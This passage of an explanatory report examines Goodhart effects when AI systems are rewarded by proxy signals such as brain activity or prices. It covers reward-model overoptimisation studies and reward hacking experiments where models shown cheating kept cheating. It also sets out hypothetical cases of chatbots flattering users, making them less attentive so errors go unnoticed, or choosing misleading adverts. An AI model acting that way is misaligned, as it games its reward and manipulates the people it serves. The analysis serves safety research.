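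The theorem covers systems, such as a chatbot writing a single answer, in which every step has a predictable effect and the reward depends only on the finished result. The rewards of the original policy must be heavy-tailed with a finite average. For the reward to soar while value stays the same, the heavy tail must come from the errors, not from value. An AI that trades in an unpredictable market doesn't quite fit these conditions, although the underlying argument about distributions is general. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which might still produce real value. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes value rise without limit.

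Training rewards an AI for its average score, so the dangerous errors are those that a particular answer or picture produces reliably. A loose electrode that fails at random can spoil a single selection, but an AI can't learn to cause failures that its actions don't affect.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available models of human ratings. They scored tens of thousands of random strings and chatbot answers, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have increased divergence by about 13 units and reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models but offer little reassurance about using a share price as an objective.

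### Errors that depend on value

Strong selection can fail even when errors are light-tailed, if the errors depend on how good a thing is. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the signal is right on average at every level of value and its errors are never heavy-tailed, yet strong selection achieves nothing. A brain decoder could fail in the same way if it read very good and very bad clips perfectly but was noisy on mediocre ones. A moderately high score would be a good sign, but nearly all of the very highest scores would belong to mediocre clips that the decoder overrated by chance.

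Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, calculate what happens when value and error are both normal but related. Let a be the variance of the value, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Above a high threshold m, the average value is approximately

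m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If value varies more than error does, stronger selection keeps raising the value of the selected items, even though the correlation between signal and value among those items shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. A designer therefore can't conclude from a vanished correlation that the AI is doing harm.

The fraction can turn negative if error varies more than value and is negatively correlated with it. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −1/4, so value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of signal. Majka and El-Mhamdi also study heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest where value is lowest. Optimisation then drives value to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail of the errors is somewhat lighter. The advice to prefer light tails is therefore unreliable when errors and value are related.

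### Splitting effort between people and the signal

So far, the AI has chosen from a fixed set of options, and the signal's errors about them already existed. An AI that acts on the world can also create new errors by putting effort into raising the signal instead of helping people.

Give an AI one unit of effort. It spends a share x on serving people, which produces a value of √x, and the rest on moving the signal directly. The signal is the sum of both effects:

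S = √x + k √(1 − x)

The square roots mean that each extra bit of effort achieves less than the one before. The number k is the strength of direct influence on the signal, compared with the influence of serving people well. To find the best x for the signal, set the derivative to zero:

1 / (2√x) = k / (2√(1 − x)), so 1 − x = k²x, and x = 1 / (1 + k²)

At that point the signal is √(1 + k²) and the value is 1 / √(1 + k²).

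| k | Effort spent on people | Signal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 90% | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 10% | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1% | 10.05 | 0.10 |

The signal times the value is always 1, so when the signal triples, the value falls to a third. An observer who sees only the signal would think the AI with k = 10 is doing ten times as well as the one with k = 0.

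Testing the signal beforehand would not reveal the problem. As long as all effort goes into serving people, signal and value are equal, however much effort there is. Researchers would therefore find a perfect correlation and report that the signal is reliable, which would be true of every case they had seen.

For a brain signal, k depends on how much more easily an AI can produce the activity through surprise, suspense or appetite than by giving people something they want. An app that chooses among ten finished clips can't do much of this, so its k is close to zero. An app that can generate its own clips and learn what each viewer reacts to has a higher k. For a market price, k depends on how far the AI's trades and announcements move the price compared with how far a real improvement would move it. An AI with a few hundred dollars has almost no direct influence on the share price of a large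 company, but the same money could greatly change the price in a decision market with six traders. If other traders notice and bet against the AI, they reduce k.

The exact numbers depend on the square roots. Without diminishing returns, an AI with k above 1 would put no effort into people. The example also assumes that the two uses of effort compete. A better film may well come with a better trailer, so the signal and the value can rise together. On the other hand, the worst outcome in the example is a value of zero, whereas an AI that frightens people to raise their brain activity leaves them worse off than if it had done nothing.

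### What researchers have measured

Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurements of over-optimisation in 2022, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Comparing the signal with the target would have required many expensive human ratings, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, to stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's judgements of pairs of answers. They then optimised a chatbot against a small model and tracked the large model's score.

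They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the large model's score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

The score rises to a peak and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. With best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/(2β), and the entire gain is gone by twice that distance. The researchers worked out the best-of-n formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

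Gao and colleagues attribute the initial gap (reflected in α) mostly to regressional Goodhart and the later decline (described by β) mostly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline came later. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not improve the large model's score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the settings. They did not expect their chatbots to be capable of adversarial strategies, and they advise against extrapolating the curves to systems that are.

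This experiment shows how far a small model can drift from a larger one. It does not measure the further gap between the larger model and the people whose judgements that model imitates.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds that, in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward past a critical point often reduces true performance. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that the problem persists across these training methods and also occurs when a system only selects among its own answers.

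Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much training data can help. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain in true reward grew roughly in line with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designers allow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Beyond a certain K, more optimisation brings nothing unless there is more data, and it may do harm.

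This is a problem for brain signals, because recording 500 times as many responses in a scanner would be very expensive. Price records are plentiful, but more of them would help a model predict prices, not learn how prices relate to what people want. The experiments used a fixed stand-in for human raters, so optimisation could not change its preferences. The results therefore apply to the selection problem, but not to steering.

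In other experiments, the signal rose without any improvement in the target. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal reasoning and rewarded it for surface features of its answers. This reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, but the true reward stayed close to zero.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found more mixed results when it trained language models on an imperfect reward and kept a true measure of success hidden from the training. Most off-the-shelf models did not learn to exploit the flaw and could still benefit from the training. But when models had first learned from examples that included cheating, many went on to cheat, and their real performance got worse. Whether an AI exploits a flawed signal therefore depends partly on whether it discovers how to do so or has been shown how.

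### When maximising a signal does no harm

Maximising a signal is harmless when the signal ranks everything the AI could do in the same order as the target. A fund that rewards its AI for profit comes close to this. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and others that, with few exceptions, no weaker agreement guarantees safety. Anyone who uses brain activity or prices to represent what people want can hardly expect perfect agreement.

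An imperfect signal can still be safe to maximise if its errors are light-tailed and unrelated to value, and if the AI can't influence them. An AI that uses old brain recordings to choose among finished clips can't influence the viewers who were recorded. But the errors in those recordings may still be related to value, for instance if accumbens activity rises for clips that are merely startling.

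Designers can also stop optimising early. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall, so moderate optimisation of a flawed signal can do a lot of good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar argument about very capable systems whose objectives score outcomes rather than actions, as brain signals and prices both do. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed objective of this kind tends to cause a catastrophe, while limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results. The paper compares an untrained robot, which is useless but safe because it just falls over, with a superintelligent one that rearranges the world to satisfy an arbitrary formula.

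It is hard to know when to stop maximising the signal. Designers would need a good measure of the target to find its peak, and they use brain signals and prices because they lack one. Zhang and colleagues' system probably stops early enough, because it involves only a handful of pictures. An app that generates thousands of clips a day for the same viewer could pass the peak while its signal was still rising.

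## How have AI systems been trained on brain signals so far?

Researchers have used brain recordings to improve AI models of vision, hearing and language, mostly by making the models represent their inputs more like the brain does. Experiments that turn brain activity into a reward have mostly involved robots and simple games. Most of them used the *error-related potential* (ErrP), a brief electrical response that appears in a person's EEG when they see a machine make a mistake. The response is involuntary, so people can give feedback just by watching.

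Turning this response into a reward takes four steps:

1. A person in an EEG cap watches a robot carry out an action.
2. The electrodes record the brain's electrical activity, and software cuts out the second or two around the action.
3. A decoder estimates the probability p that this stretch of EEG contains an ErrP. Researchers have trained it beforehand on recordings of people watching actions that the researchers knew to be right or wrong.
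4. Software converts p into a number such as 1 − p, which is high when the person seems not to have noticed a mistake. It usually adds this number to a reward for the task itself.

The robot then adjusts its policy to raise the total. The brain signal adds the most to that total when nobody notices a mistake, even if the robot made one.

### Learning from noticed mistakes

In 2017, robotics researchers in Bremen used ErrPs to teach a robot arm whether to move left, right or forward in response to each hand gesture. The arm's only reward was 1 if the decoder found no ErrP in the EEG after a movement, and 0 if it found one.

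Seven people tried this with a simulated arm. The decoder's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of mistakes it caught and the share of correct movements it passed, was 91%. The arm made fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first. Seven people, two of whom had also used the simulated arm, then controlled a real one with gestures they chose freely. Balanced accuracy was 90%, ranging from 73% to 98% between people. In both cases, the researchers had already shown the arm a few gestures with perfect feedback, which gave it a head start.

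In 2020, Xu and colleagues used error-related potentials (ErrPs) to train an agent, a system that chooses actions, to find its way around a maze or grid in simple computer games. The agent learned faster with the brain signal, and a decoder trained on one game also worked on others.

Later experiments involved harder movements but less contact with people. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles such as a lemon and a cereal box. They compared three reward functions. The first rewarded the arm for completing the task and penalised collisions. The second also rewarded it for staying close to an ideal path, which engineers have to specify in advance. The third replaced the path reward with 1 − p, where p is an ErrP decoder's estimate of the probability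 that a person perceived an error. In the final third of training, the arm succeeded in 0% of attempts with the task reward alone, 54% with the path reward added and 39% with the brain signal added instead. Most of the decoders were between 70% and 90% accurate.

The brain signal helped a great deal, but nobody was watching this arm. During training, Kim and colleagues replayed EEG from a public dataset in which twelve people had watched a real robot make mistakes. A replayed recording is only informative if a response to a mistake plays when the new arm makes one, and the people in the recordings can't decide when that is. The experiment is good evidence that an arm can learn from a signal as noisy as EEG. Since those twelve people never saw the arm, it is much weaker evidence that the arm learned what they wanted.

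### When the brain signal counts for too much

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same dataset to find out how much weight the brain signal should get. Their reward at each step was

total reward = task reward + α (0.5 − p)

so the arm gained when the decoder thought a mistake unlikely and lost when it thought one likely. The number α sets how much this matters.

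| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no brain signal) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

A moderate weight helped, but at α = 0.5 the arm did worse than with no brain signal. Success rates varied widely, with standard deviations between 0.32 and 0.45, so small differences in the table mean little. Kim and colleagues think that a high weight amplified the decoder's noise and made the arm's movements overcautious, which would fit the low number of collisions.

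An arm could also have an incentive to be overcautious. Suppose that the decoder gives p = 0.2 whenever the arm drifts about harmlessly. At α = 0.5, every such step earns 0.15, and a hundred of them earn 15. If finishing the task earns less than that and stops further rewards, the arm earns more by never finishing. The published figures don't separate the brain reward from the task reward, so they can't show whether the arm was collecting more brain reward as it failed, which would be a Goodhart effect, or failing only because of noise. It is also unclear how the researchers matched the replayed recordings to the arm's movements.

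In the earlier experiment with the can, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results. Designers therefore can't assume that a weight that worked for one robot will suit another.

### How a decoder's mistakes become rewards

Imagine that a decoder raises an alarm after a share h of mistakes and a share f of correct actions, and that the robot earns 1 whenever there is no alarm. A correct action then earns 1 − f on average and a mistake earns 1 − h, so the advantage of acting correctly is

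h − f = 2b − 1

where b is the balanced accuracy. At 91% the advantage is 0.82, and at 70% it is 0.40.

If the decoder's errors are random, the robot still improves but needs more practice. To tell a good action from a bad one equally reliably, it needs about eleven times as many trials with a 70% accurate decoder as with a 91% accurate one, assuming that missed mistakes and false alarms are equally common. Extra trials are easy to run in a simulator, which helps explain why even weak decoders were useful to Kim's robot arms, but a person wearing an EEG cap would get tired.

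More training does not help when the decoder makes the same mistakes every time. Suppose a quick grip scratches the back of a can, where the observer can't see it, and causes an alarm only 10% of the time. A careful grip does no damage but looks awkward, and causes an alarm 20% of the time. The quick grip earns an average reward of 0.9 and the careful one 0.8, so the robot learns to use the quick grip, and does so more reliably the longer it trains.

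Such errors matter more as the robot improves. In the Bremen training sessions, one movement in nine was a mistake. If a decoder caught 91% of mistakes and passed 91% of correct movements, about 56% of the movements it flagged would be actual mistakes. If the robot improved until only one movement in fifty was a mistake, that share would fall to about 17%. Most of the remaining differences in reward would then reflect which correct movements the decoder wrongly flags.

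### Blood oxygen and robot performance

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello and others trained decoders to estimate an agent's performance from fNIRS signals instead of EEG. Some decoders classified the agent's actions as good or bad, some used three grades, and some estimated the size of the error.

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (July 2026), Santaniello, Brower and colleagues used these decoders to train a simulated robot to pick up a block. The brain data came from 21 people who had watched a robot do the task or steered it themselves. The two-grade decoders reached F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72, and the three-grade decoders 0.47 to 0.50. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

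The researchers tried using the decoder's output at three points in the learning process:

- **The reward**, as in the ErrP experiments.
- **The Q-value**, which is the agent's estimate of how much reward it will eventually collect if it takes a certain action in a certain situation.
- **The replay priority**, which determines how often the agent goes back over a stored experience.

At each point, the software added a typical value for the grade the decoder had chosen, scaled by the decoder's confidence. Adjusting the Q-values clearly improved learning over a baseline that used the same stored experiences without the brain signal. Adjusting the replay priority helped a little, and adjusting the reward made almost no difference. Santaniello and colleagues report these gains as learning curves, each averaged over five runs, and give no single figure for the improvement. The signal helped most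 at the start of training and no longer helped once the robot was succeeding in much more than a fifth of its attempts.

To check that the brain signal caused the gain, the researchers randomly corrupted the decoder's output. The more they corrupted it, the closer the Q-value method's performance fell to the baseline. This control makes the gain more believable than the curves alone would.

The reward made surprisingly little difference, given how much it helped the arm with the can. This may be because the baseline here already used a technique for learning from failed attempts, so an extra reward could add less.

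The decoders' training labels also came from comparing the robot's actions with those of near-optimal policies, not from asking the participants what they thought. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not match people's judgements. A perfect decoder would only reproduce these labels, which the researchers had already calculated, so the experiment can't show that brain activity reveals wants that are hard to measure in other ways.

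### Adding brain activity to a chatbot's reward

A robot can learn from live ErrPs only while someone wears a headset, and the response arrives only after the mistake. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) describes a way to avoid both problems for a self-driving car. The researchers recorded people's EEG responses to driving scenes, trained a model to predict the response from the image alone, and made that prediction part of the car's reward.

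Donoso proposes a formula for chatbots in which a prediction could likewise replace a live recording. The formula adds the rating score r to α times the brain signal B, which could come from the ventral striatum or parts of the frontal cortex, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the chatbot. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of how many times as often the chatbot gives an answer as the earlier version did. It is zero if both give the answer equally often, and about 2.3β if the chatbot now gives it ten times as often.

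The weight α works like an exchange rate, since one unit of brain signal makes up for α units of rating. Suppose that a chatbot is equally likely to give two answers. A frank one has a rating of 2 and a brain signal of 0, while a flattering one has a rating of 1 and a brain signal of 3. The policy that maximises the formula multiplies each answer's old probability by

e^((r + αB)/β)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the frank answer scores 2 and the flattering one 1.6, so the chatbot flatters less than 2% of the time. With α = 0.5, the flattering answer scores 2.5, and the chatbot flatters more than 99% of the time. Choosing α well would require knowing how much the brain signal reveals about what people want beyond what their ratings already show.

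Donoso also suggests using brain activity to judge how confident raters are, so that hesitant ratings count for less. The chatbot would then not be rewarded directly for raising brain activity, but it could still benefit from making raters feel confident.

The technical risks Donoso discusses are mainly noise and overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of the few people recorded. The suggested remedies include recording more people and combining several kinds of scanner, which would make B more accurate on ordinary answers. But training pushes a chatbot towards answers with an unusually high B, and B may be high for those answers because of its remaining errors, as happened with models of human ratings in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

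### Better pictures through EEG

Donoso cites the picture experiment by Zhang and colleagues as possible early evidence for the approach. In this experiment, an EEG decoder's output determines whether the system keeps a picture or generates another. Each of the ten volunteers completed 130 trials. With GPT-4o Image as the generator, they were satisfied with 65% of the first pictures and 92% of the final ones, and their average rating rose from 3.67 to 4.16 out of 5. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator, satisfaction rose from 3% to 28%.

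Zhang and colleagues' system uses the EEG only to determine whether to try again. A language model chooses what to change based on the picture and the original request, so the pictures might have improved without any brain signal. Zhang and colleagues argue that the steady improvement over five rounds shows the EEG guiding the system towards better pictures, but their main comparison is with the first picture, which doesn't separate the effect of the EEG from that of the extra attempts.

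A rough estimate of the effect of filtering alone assumes that the decoder is right 81% of the time about both good and bad pictures, and that new pictures are no better than the first. People would then be satisfied with about 88% of the GPT-4o pictures that passed, close to the reported 92%. For Stable Diffusion XL the figure would be only about 13%, so the rewriting probably contributed more there.

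Under the same assumptions, a bad picture has a 19% chance of passing. If the system draws five bad pictures in a row and the decoder's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. Repeated attempts therefore make a false success more likely, even if the generator learns nothing about the decoder.

### What would change with a capable chatbot

In the robot and picture experiments, researchers reported no cases of a system manipulating its observer. They measured things like success, collisions and picture quality, so they could have missed subtle manipulation, but these systems also had very little opportunity for it.

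These systems had limited abilities. The Bremen arm could choose from only three movements, none of which could flatter or distract anyone. Kim's arm still dropped the can, hit something or otherwise failed in most attempts. A capable chatbot, by contrast, can reassure people, agree with them or change the subject, and it has learned from a vast amount of text how people tend to react.

The robots also had little to gain from influencing people's future reactions. The Bremen arm's learning algorithm treated every gesture as a separate episode, so an action got no credit for making the person easier to please later. A chatbot rewarded for a whole conversation, by contrast, could lower someone's expectations in the first few messages and then earn more reward by pleasantly surprising them.

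In the arm experiments that followed, a simulator checked whether the arm had completed its task, and pleasing people couldn't change the result. The Bremen arm had no such check, but it could please people only by moving in the right direction. A chatbot that writes software could keep an independent check, because a program can test its code. When a chatbot gives advice or comfort, the other reward in Donoso's formula comes from human ratings. Flattery might raise both the ratings and the brain signal, so neither would correct the other.

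Finally, the robots barely affected the people whose brain signals rewarded them. Kim's robot arms and Santaniello's robot learned from old recordings, which they could not alter. Zhang and colleagues gave their volunteers regular breaks and asked how alert they felt, because the decoder needs people who are paying attention. A chatbot, however, affects the user with every message. If it were rewarded for the absence of ErrPs, it could earn more reward when the user was too bored, distracted or trusting to notice its mistakes, so training could favour messages that make users less attentive.

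## Can an AI raise a brain signal by choosing what a person sees and hears?

Neuroscientists have built systems designed to change a viewer's brain activity, usually to find out what a group of neurons responds to. The researchers choose a target in the brain, and software searches for pictures that raise activity there.

### Pictures made for a single neuron

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, made pictures that caused chosen neurons in monkeys to fire faster than they normally do. The neurons were in V4, an area of the visual cortex that responds to curves, patches of colour and fragments of shapes. The researchers first recorded the neurons' responses to 640 grey-scale pictures of things like cars, chairs and faces (described in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*). They used the recordings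 to fit a model that predicted each neuron's firing from the picture. They then used software to adjust new pictures to raise the predicted firing, and showed these to the monkeys.

MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that the neurons responded about 40% more, on average, than they did to ordinary pictures. The researchers could also raise the activity of most of the neurons they tested individually, with little increase in the neighbouring neurons. That same year, Edgar Walker and colleagues used a similar method on the mouse visual cortex.

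Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, did without a model of the brain and let the monkey's own neurons guide the search. They used an image generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The experiment ran in rounds:

1. The monkey saw 40 pictures for a tenth of a second each. In the first round, these were random textures.
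2. Electrodes counted how often the neuron fired after each picture.
3. Software kept the number lists behind the ten best pictures and made 30 new lists by mixing and randomly altering lists that had done well.
4. The generator drew the new pictures, and the next round began.

Each session lasted one to three hours and up to 250 rounds, long enough to search through thousands of pictures using a single neuron's responses. Ponce and colleagues ran 46 of these experiments on six monkeys, and the response to the generated pictures changed significantly in 45. The average increase ranged from 25 to 84 spikes a second, depending on the monkey. Responses to a fixed set of ordinary pictures stayed roughly level or fell slightly, so the neurons weren't just becoming more excitable.

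When Ponce and colleagues retested one neuron two days later, showing each picture at least ten times, pictures from later rounds still produced stronger responses than pictures from earlier ones. This suggests that the improvement was not only due to luck in picking the highest of thousands of noisy readings. Among 2,550 ordinary pictures, the neuron had responded most strongly to the faces and torsos of monkeys. The generated pictures showed a brown object topped by a smaller pinkish shape with dark spots. At another site in the brain, an ordinary picture produced a slightly stronger response than any generated picture. It showed one of the animals' daily caretakers in a protective mask and gown.

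Neuroscientists often call both designs closed-loop experiments. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* uses the term for the design in which software searches a model and researchers test the finished pictures on a brain. Of the two, only Ponce and colleagues' design used each response to help determine the next pictures.

### Pictures chosen for regions of the human brain

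Researchers can rarely put electrodes into people's brains, so most human experiments rely on scanners or scalp recordings, which combine the activity of huge numbers of neurons. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2023) used fMRI to target three regions that respond most to faces, bodies and written words, respectively.

The researchers fitted a model to each of eight people's brain responses, using scans taken while each person looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They then averaged the models' predictions for 72,000 photographs. For each brain region, they took the 40 photographs with the highest predicted activity and 40 with predicted activity close to average. An image generator produced 40 more of each kind. Six new people then looked at these 480 images in a scanner.

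In all three regions, the high-scoring images produced more activity than the average ones. The models were fitted to eight people but worked on six others, which is more interesting than the increase itself, since anyone could raise activity in a face region by showing faces. The effect was larger where the models predicted a person's responses more accurately.

Generating images had little advantage over choosing photographs. In the face and body regions, the two kinds of image did about equally well. In the word region, photographs did better, perhaps because the generator couldn't write legible text. It drew speedometers, bottles and watches, while the photographs included road signs. Generated images did better in only two regions, neither of which was among the three main targets. A video app with a large library might therefore be able to raise this kind of activity without generating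 anything.

In a second session, Gu and colleagues tailored the face images to each person, using a model adjusted to that person's first scan. In the targeted region, these images did not produce a significantly stronger response than images tailored to someone else (a difference of 0.07 in standardised units, p = 0.44). In three other face regions, further along the visual pathway, the response was stronger by 0.11 to 0.18. Tailoring the choice of photographs to each person brought no significant gain in any region.

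Gu and colleagues think their control was weaker than in the monkey experiments partly because they had to design the images between scans. Changing the images during a scan, in response to brain activity, would have been difficult with fMRI.

### How MindPilot searches for a picture

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, used live recordings from people, with EEG instead of fMRI. MindPilot doesn't try to make brain activity as strong as possible. It looks for a picture u whose EEG response resembles a chosen target response, by maximising

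sim(f(g(u)), y)

Here g turns the picture into an EEG response, through either a person's brain or a model of one. The function f reduces the response to a list of features, and y is the same kind of list for the target. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The loop has five steps:

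1. The system presents a batch of pictures, chosen at random to begin with.
2. It records or predicts the EEG response to each one.
3. It scores each response by its similarity to the target.
4. A *surrogate model* estimates, from the scores so far, how to change a picture to raise its score. This step is necessary because nobody can calculate how a brain's response would change if a picture were slightly different.
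5. An image generator uses these estimates and mixes features of the best pictures to draw new ones. The best old pictures stay in the running, a few unused pictures join them, and the loop starts again.

For most of the tests, Li and colleagues replaced the person with a model. They trained image-recognition networks on recordings from ten people to predict the EEG at 17 electrodes over the back of the head. The network used in the main simulation made predictions that had a correlation of 0.33 with real recordings. By a conservative estimate, noise in the recordings limits any model to about 0.39, so this one did well, although it explained only about a tenth of the variation in the EEG.

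The table shows how similar the simulated responses were to the target.

| Simulated brain | Random pictures | First round | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Person 7 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average of all ten | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

More than half of the average increase came in the first round. Li and colleagues attribute only the remaining 0.11 to the closed loop. They also selected the best round afterwards, which makes the result look better than reporting the last round would.

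A generated picture could score high without resembling its target. In one check, image-recognition software matched each generated picture to either its target or another picture. It matched 67% to their targets, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

### MindPilot with ten volunteers

In the live experiment, ten people memorised a target picture for one minute, then saw other pictures for five seconds each while the system used their EEG to choose what came next. They rated each picture's similarity to the target from 0 to 1, but the system did not use these ratings. On average, the ratings rose over ten rounds, which suggests that the EEG was guiding the search towards the target. But the ratings could also have risen because people's memory of the target faded.

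Li and colleagues then checked whether the EEG scores agreed with the ratings. They found a correlation, but only after dropping four of the ten people because of poor recordings. They give no numerical threshold for what counted as poor, so readers can't tell how much the choice of people affected the result.

To keep up with the volunteers, the software also skipped a slow but common step that removes the effects of eye and muscle movements from EEG. An AI that searched for long enough might find pictures that raise its score by causing certain eye movements, while barely changing what people are thinking about.

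In a separate task, the volunteers saw each picture for only two seconds and rated how it made them feel, from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant). The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds. But the system learned from the ratings and didn't use the EEG to choose pictures. The result shows that software can find more pleasant pictures if people report which ones are pleasant. This is the MindPilot result closest to what people value, but it depended on the self-reports that brain signals are supposed to replace.

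### Different pictures, same response

Li and colleagues acknowledge that very different pictures can produce similar EEG responses. They compare this to *metamers*, physically different stimuli that produce the same response. For example, a screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light, and the eye can't tell the mixture from pure yellow light.

Some of this is unavoidable, because a recording contains fewer numbers than a picture. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of

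256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608

numbers, while a simulated EEG response in MindPilot has 17 electrodes and 250 points in time, or 4,250 numbers. If the response changes smoothly with the picture, there are at least 196,608 − 4,250 = 192,358 independent directions in which someone could change the picture slightly with almost no effect on the response. Most of these changes would be too faint for anyone to notice.

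Larger changes can also leave a response intact. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), researchers generated the picture that most excited each of many mouse neurons, then a set of varied pictures that should also excite that neuron. For comparison, they altered the original picture at random, keeping the results closer to it than any of the varied pictures were. The randomly altered pictures produced only 55% of the response that the varied pictures did. A neuron can therefore respond strongly to many different pictures, and software can find them.

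This gives an AI room to pursue other goals. Suppose an honest advert and a misleading one produce the same EEG response, and an AI earns reward for both the response and the number of sales. Both adverts earn the same reward for the EEG response, so the AI will learn to show whichever one sells more. Adding electrodes might distinguish these two adverts, but other adverts would still produce identical recordings.

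### Optimising against a predicted brain

A *brain encoding model* predicts brain activity from what a person sees, hears or reads, so software can search for stimuli that raise a chosen brain signal without scanning anyone. Meta released one called TRIBE v2 in March 2026. It uses features from other AI models that process video, sound and text, and predicts the fMRI response at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *NeuroWorld* that TRIBE v2 can also predict responses for people who were not in its training data. A marketer could use such a model to score a hundred versions of an advert by the brain response it predicts for each.

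The model is also much easier to optimise against than a person. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) describes a search for still pictures that would maximise the model's predicted activity in seven visual areas. Because the whole model is software, the researchers could calculate how a small change to each part of a picture would affect the prediction. They adjusted each picture 3,000 times on a single consumer graphics card, always in the direction that raised the predicted activity.

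The table shows the activity that TRIBE v2 predicted in a region that responds to faces.

| Picture | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.02 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.04 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.08 |
| Optimised picture | 0.34 |

The optimised pictures contained shapes like eyes, noses and mouths, so the model had learned some of what this region responds to. But the best of them scored about four times as high as a photograph of a real face. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the software added a fine pink and teal texture, which raised the prediction without making the picture more like a face. The highest-scoring picture also didn't always look the most like a face.

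Bladon and Bent compared the optimised pictures with only one photograph and one drawing, and they did not scan anyone. Some of the predicted increase might be genuine, because real neurons can also respond more strongly to artificial pictures than to natural ones, as the monkey experiments showed. MIT News reports that the models in Bashivan and colleagues' experiment were nearly 90% accurate for ordinary pictures but only about 54% accurate for the synthetic ones, although the synthetic pictures did excite the neurons.

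A simple calculation shows why a search picks up both real effects and errors. Suppose that the predicted activity is the real activity plus an error, and that different changes to the picture raise each of them. Let r be how steeply the real activity rises in its own best direction, and e how steeply the error rises in its. A small step in the direction that raises the prediction fastest increases the real activity in proportion to r² and the error in proportion to e². The real share of the predicted gain is therefore

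r² / (r² + e²)

If the model's error rises twice as steeply as the real activity, only a fifth of the predicted gain is real. This happens even if the model was accurate for the starting picture, because the search moves towards pictures where the model is wrong.

Dong and colleagues point out another weakness of TRIBE v2 and similar models, which can use later parts of a video to predict the response to earlier ones. This may not matter when predicting the response to a finished film. But an AI editing the film could raise the predicted response to the opening scene by changing the ending, which wouldn't affect how a first-time viewer responds to the opening.

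Researchers can make these errors harder to exploit by restricting the search. Bladon and Bent kept their main pictures grey and low-resolution, which left less room for meaningless texture. Gu and colleagues set their generator to stay close to natural photographs. The MIT researchers hoped to retrain their models on responses to the synthetic pictures, which would correct the errors a search had found. A new search might find other errors, and researchers would again need a living brain to check them.

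A more accurate model would leave an AI fewer errors to exploit, but Gu and colleagues' results suggest it would also make the AI better at changing people's actual brain activity. That is an improvement only if the activity is a good guide to what people want.

### Predicted brain activity and YouTube replays

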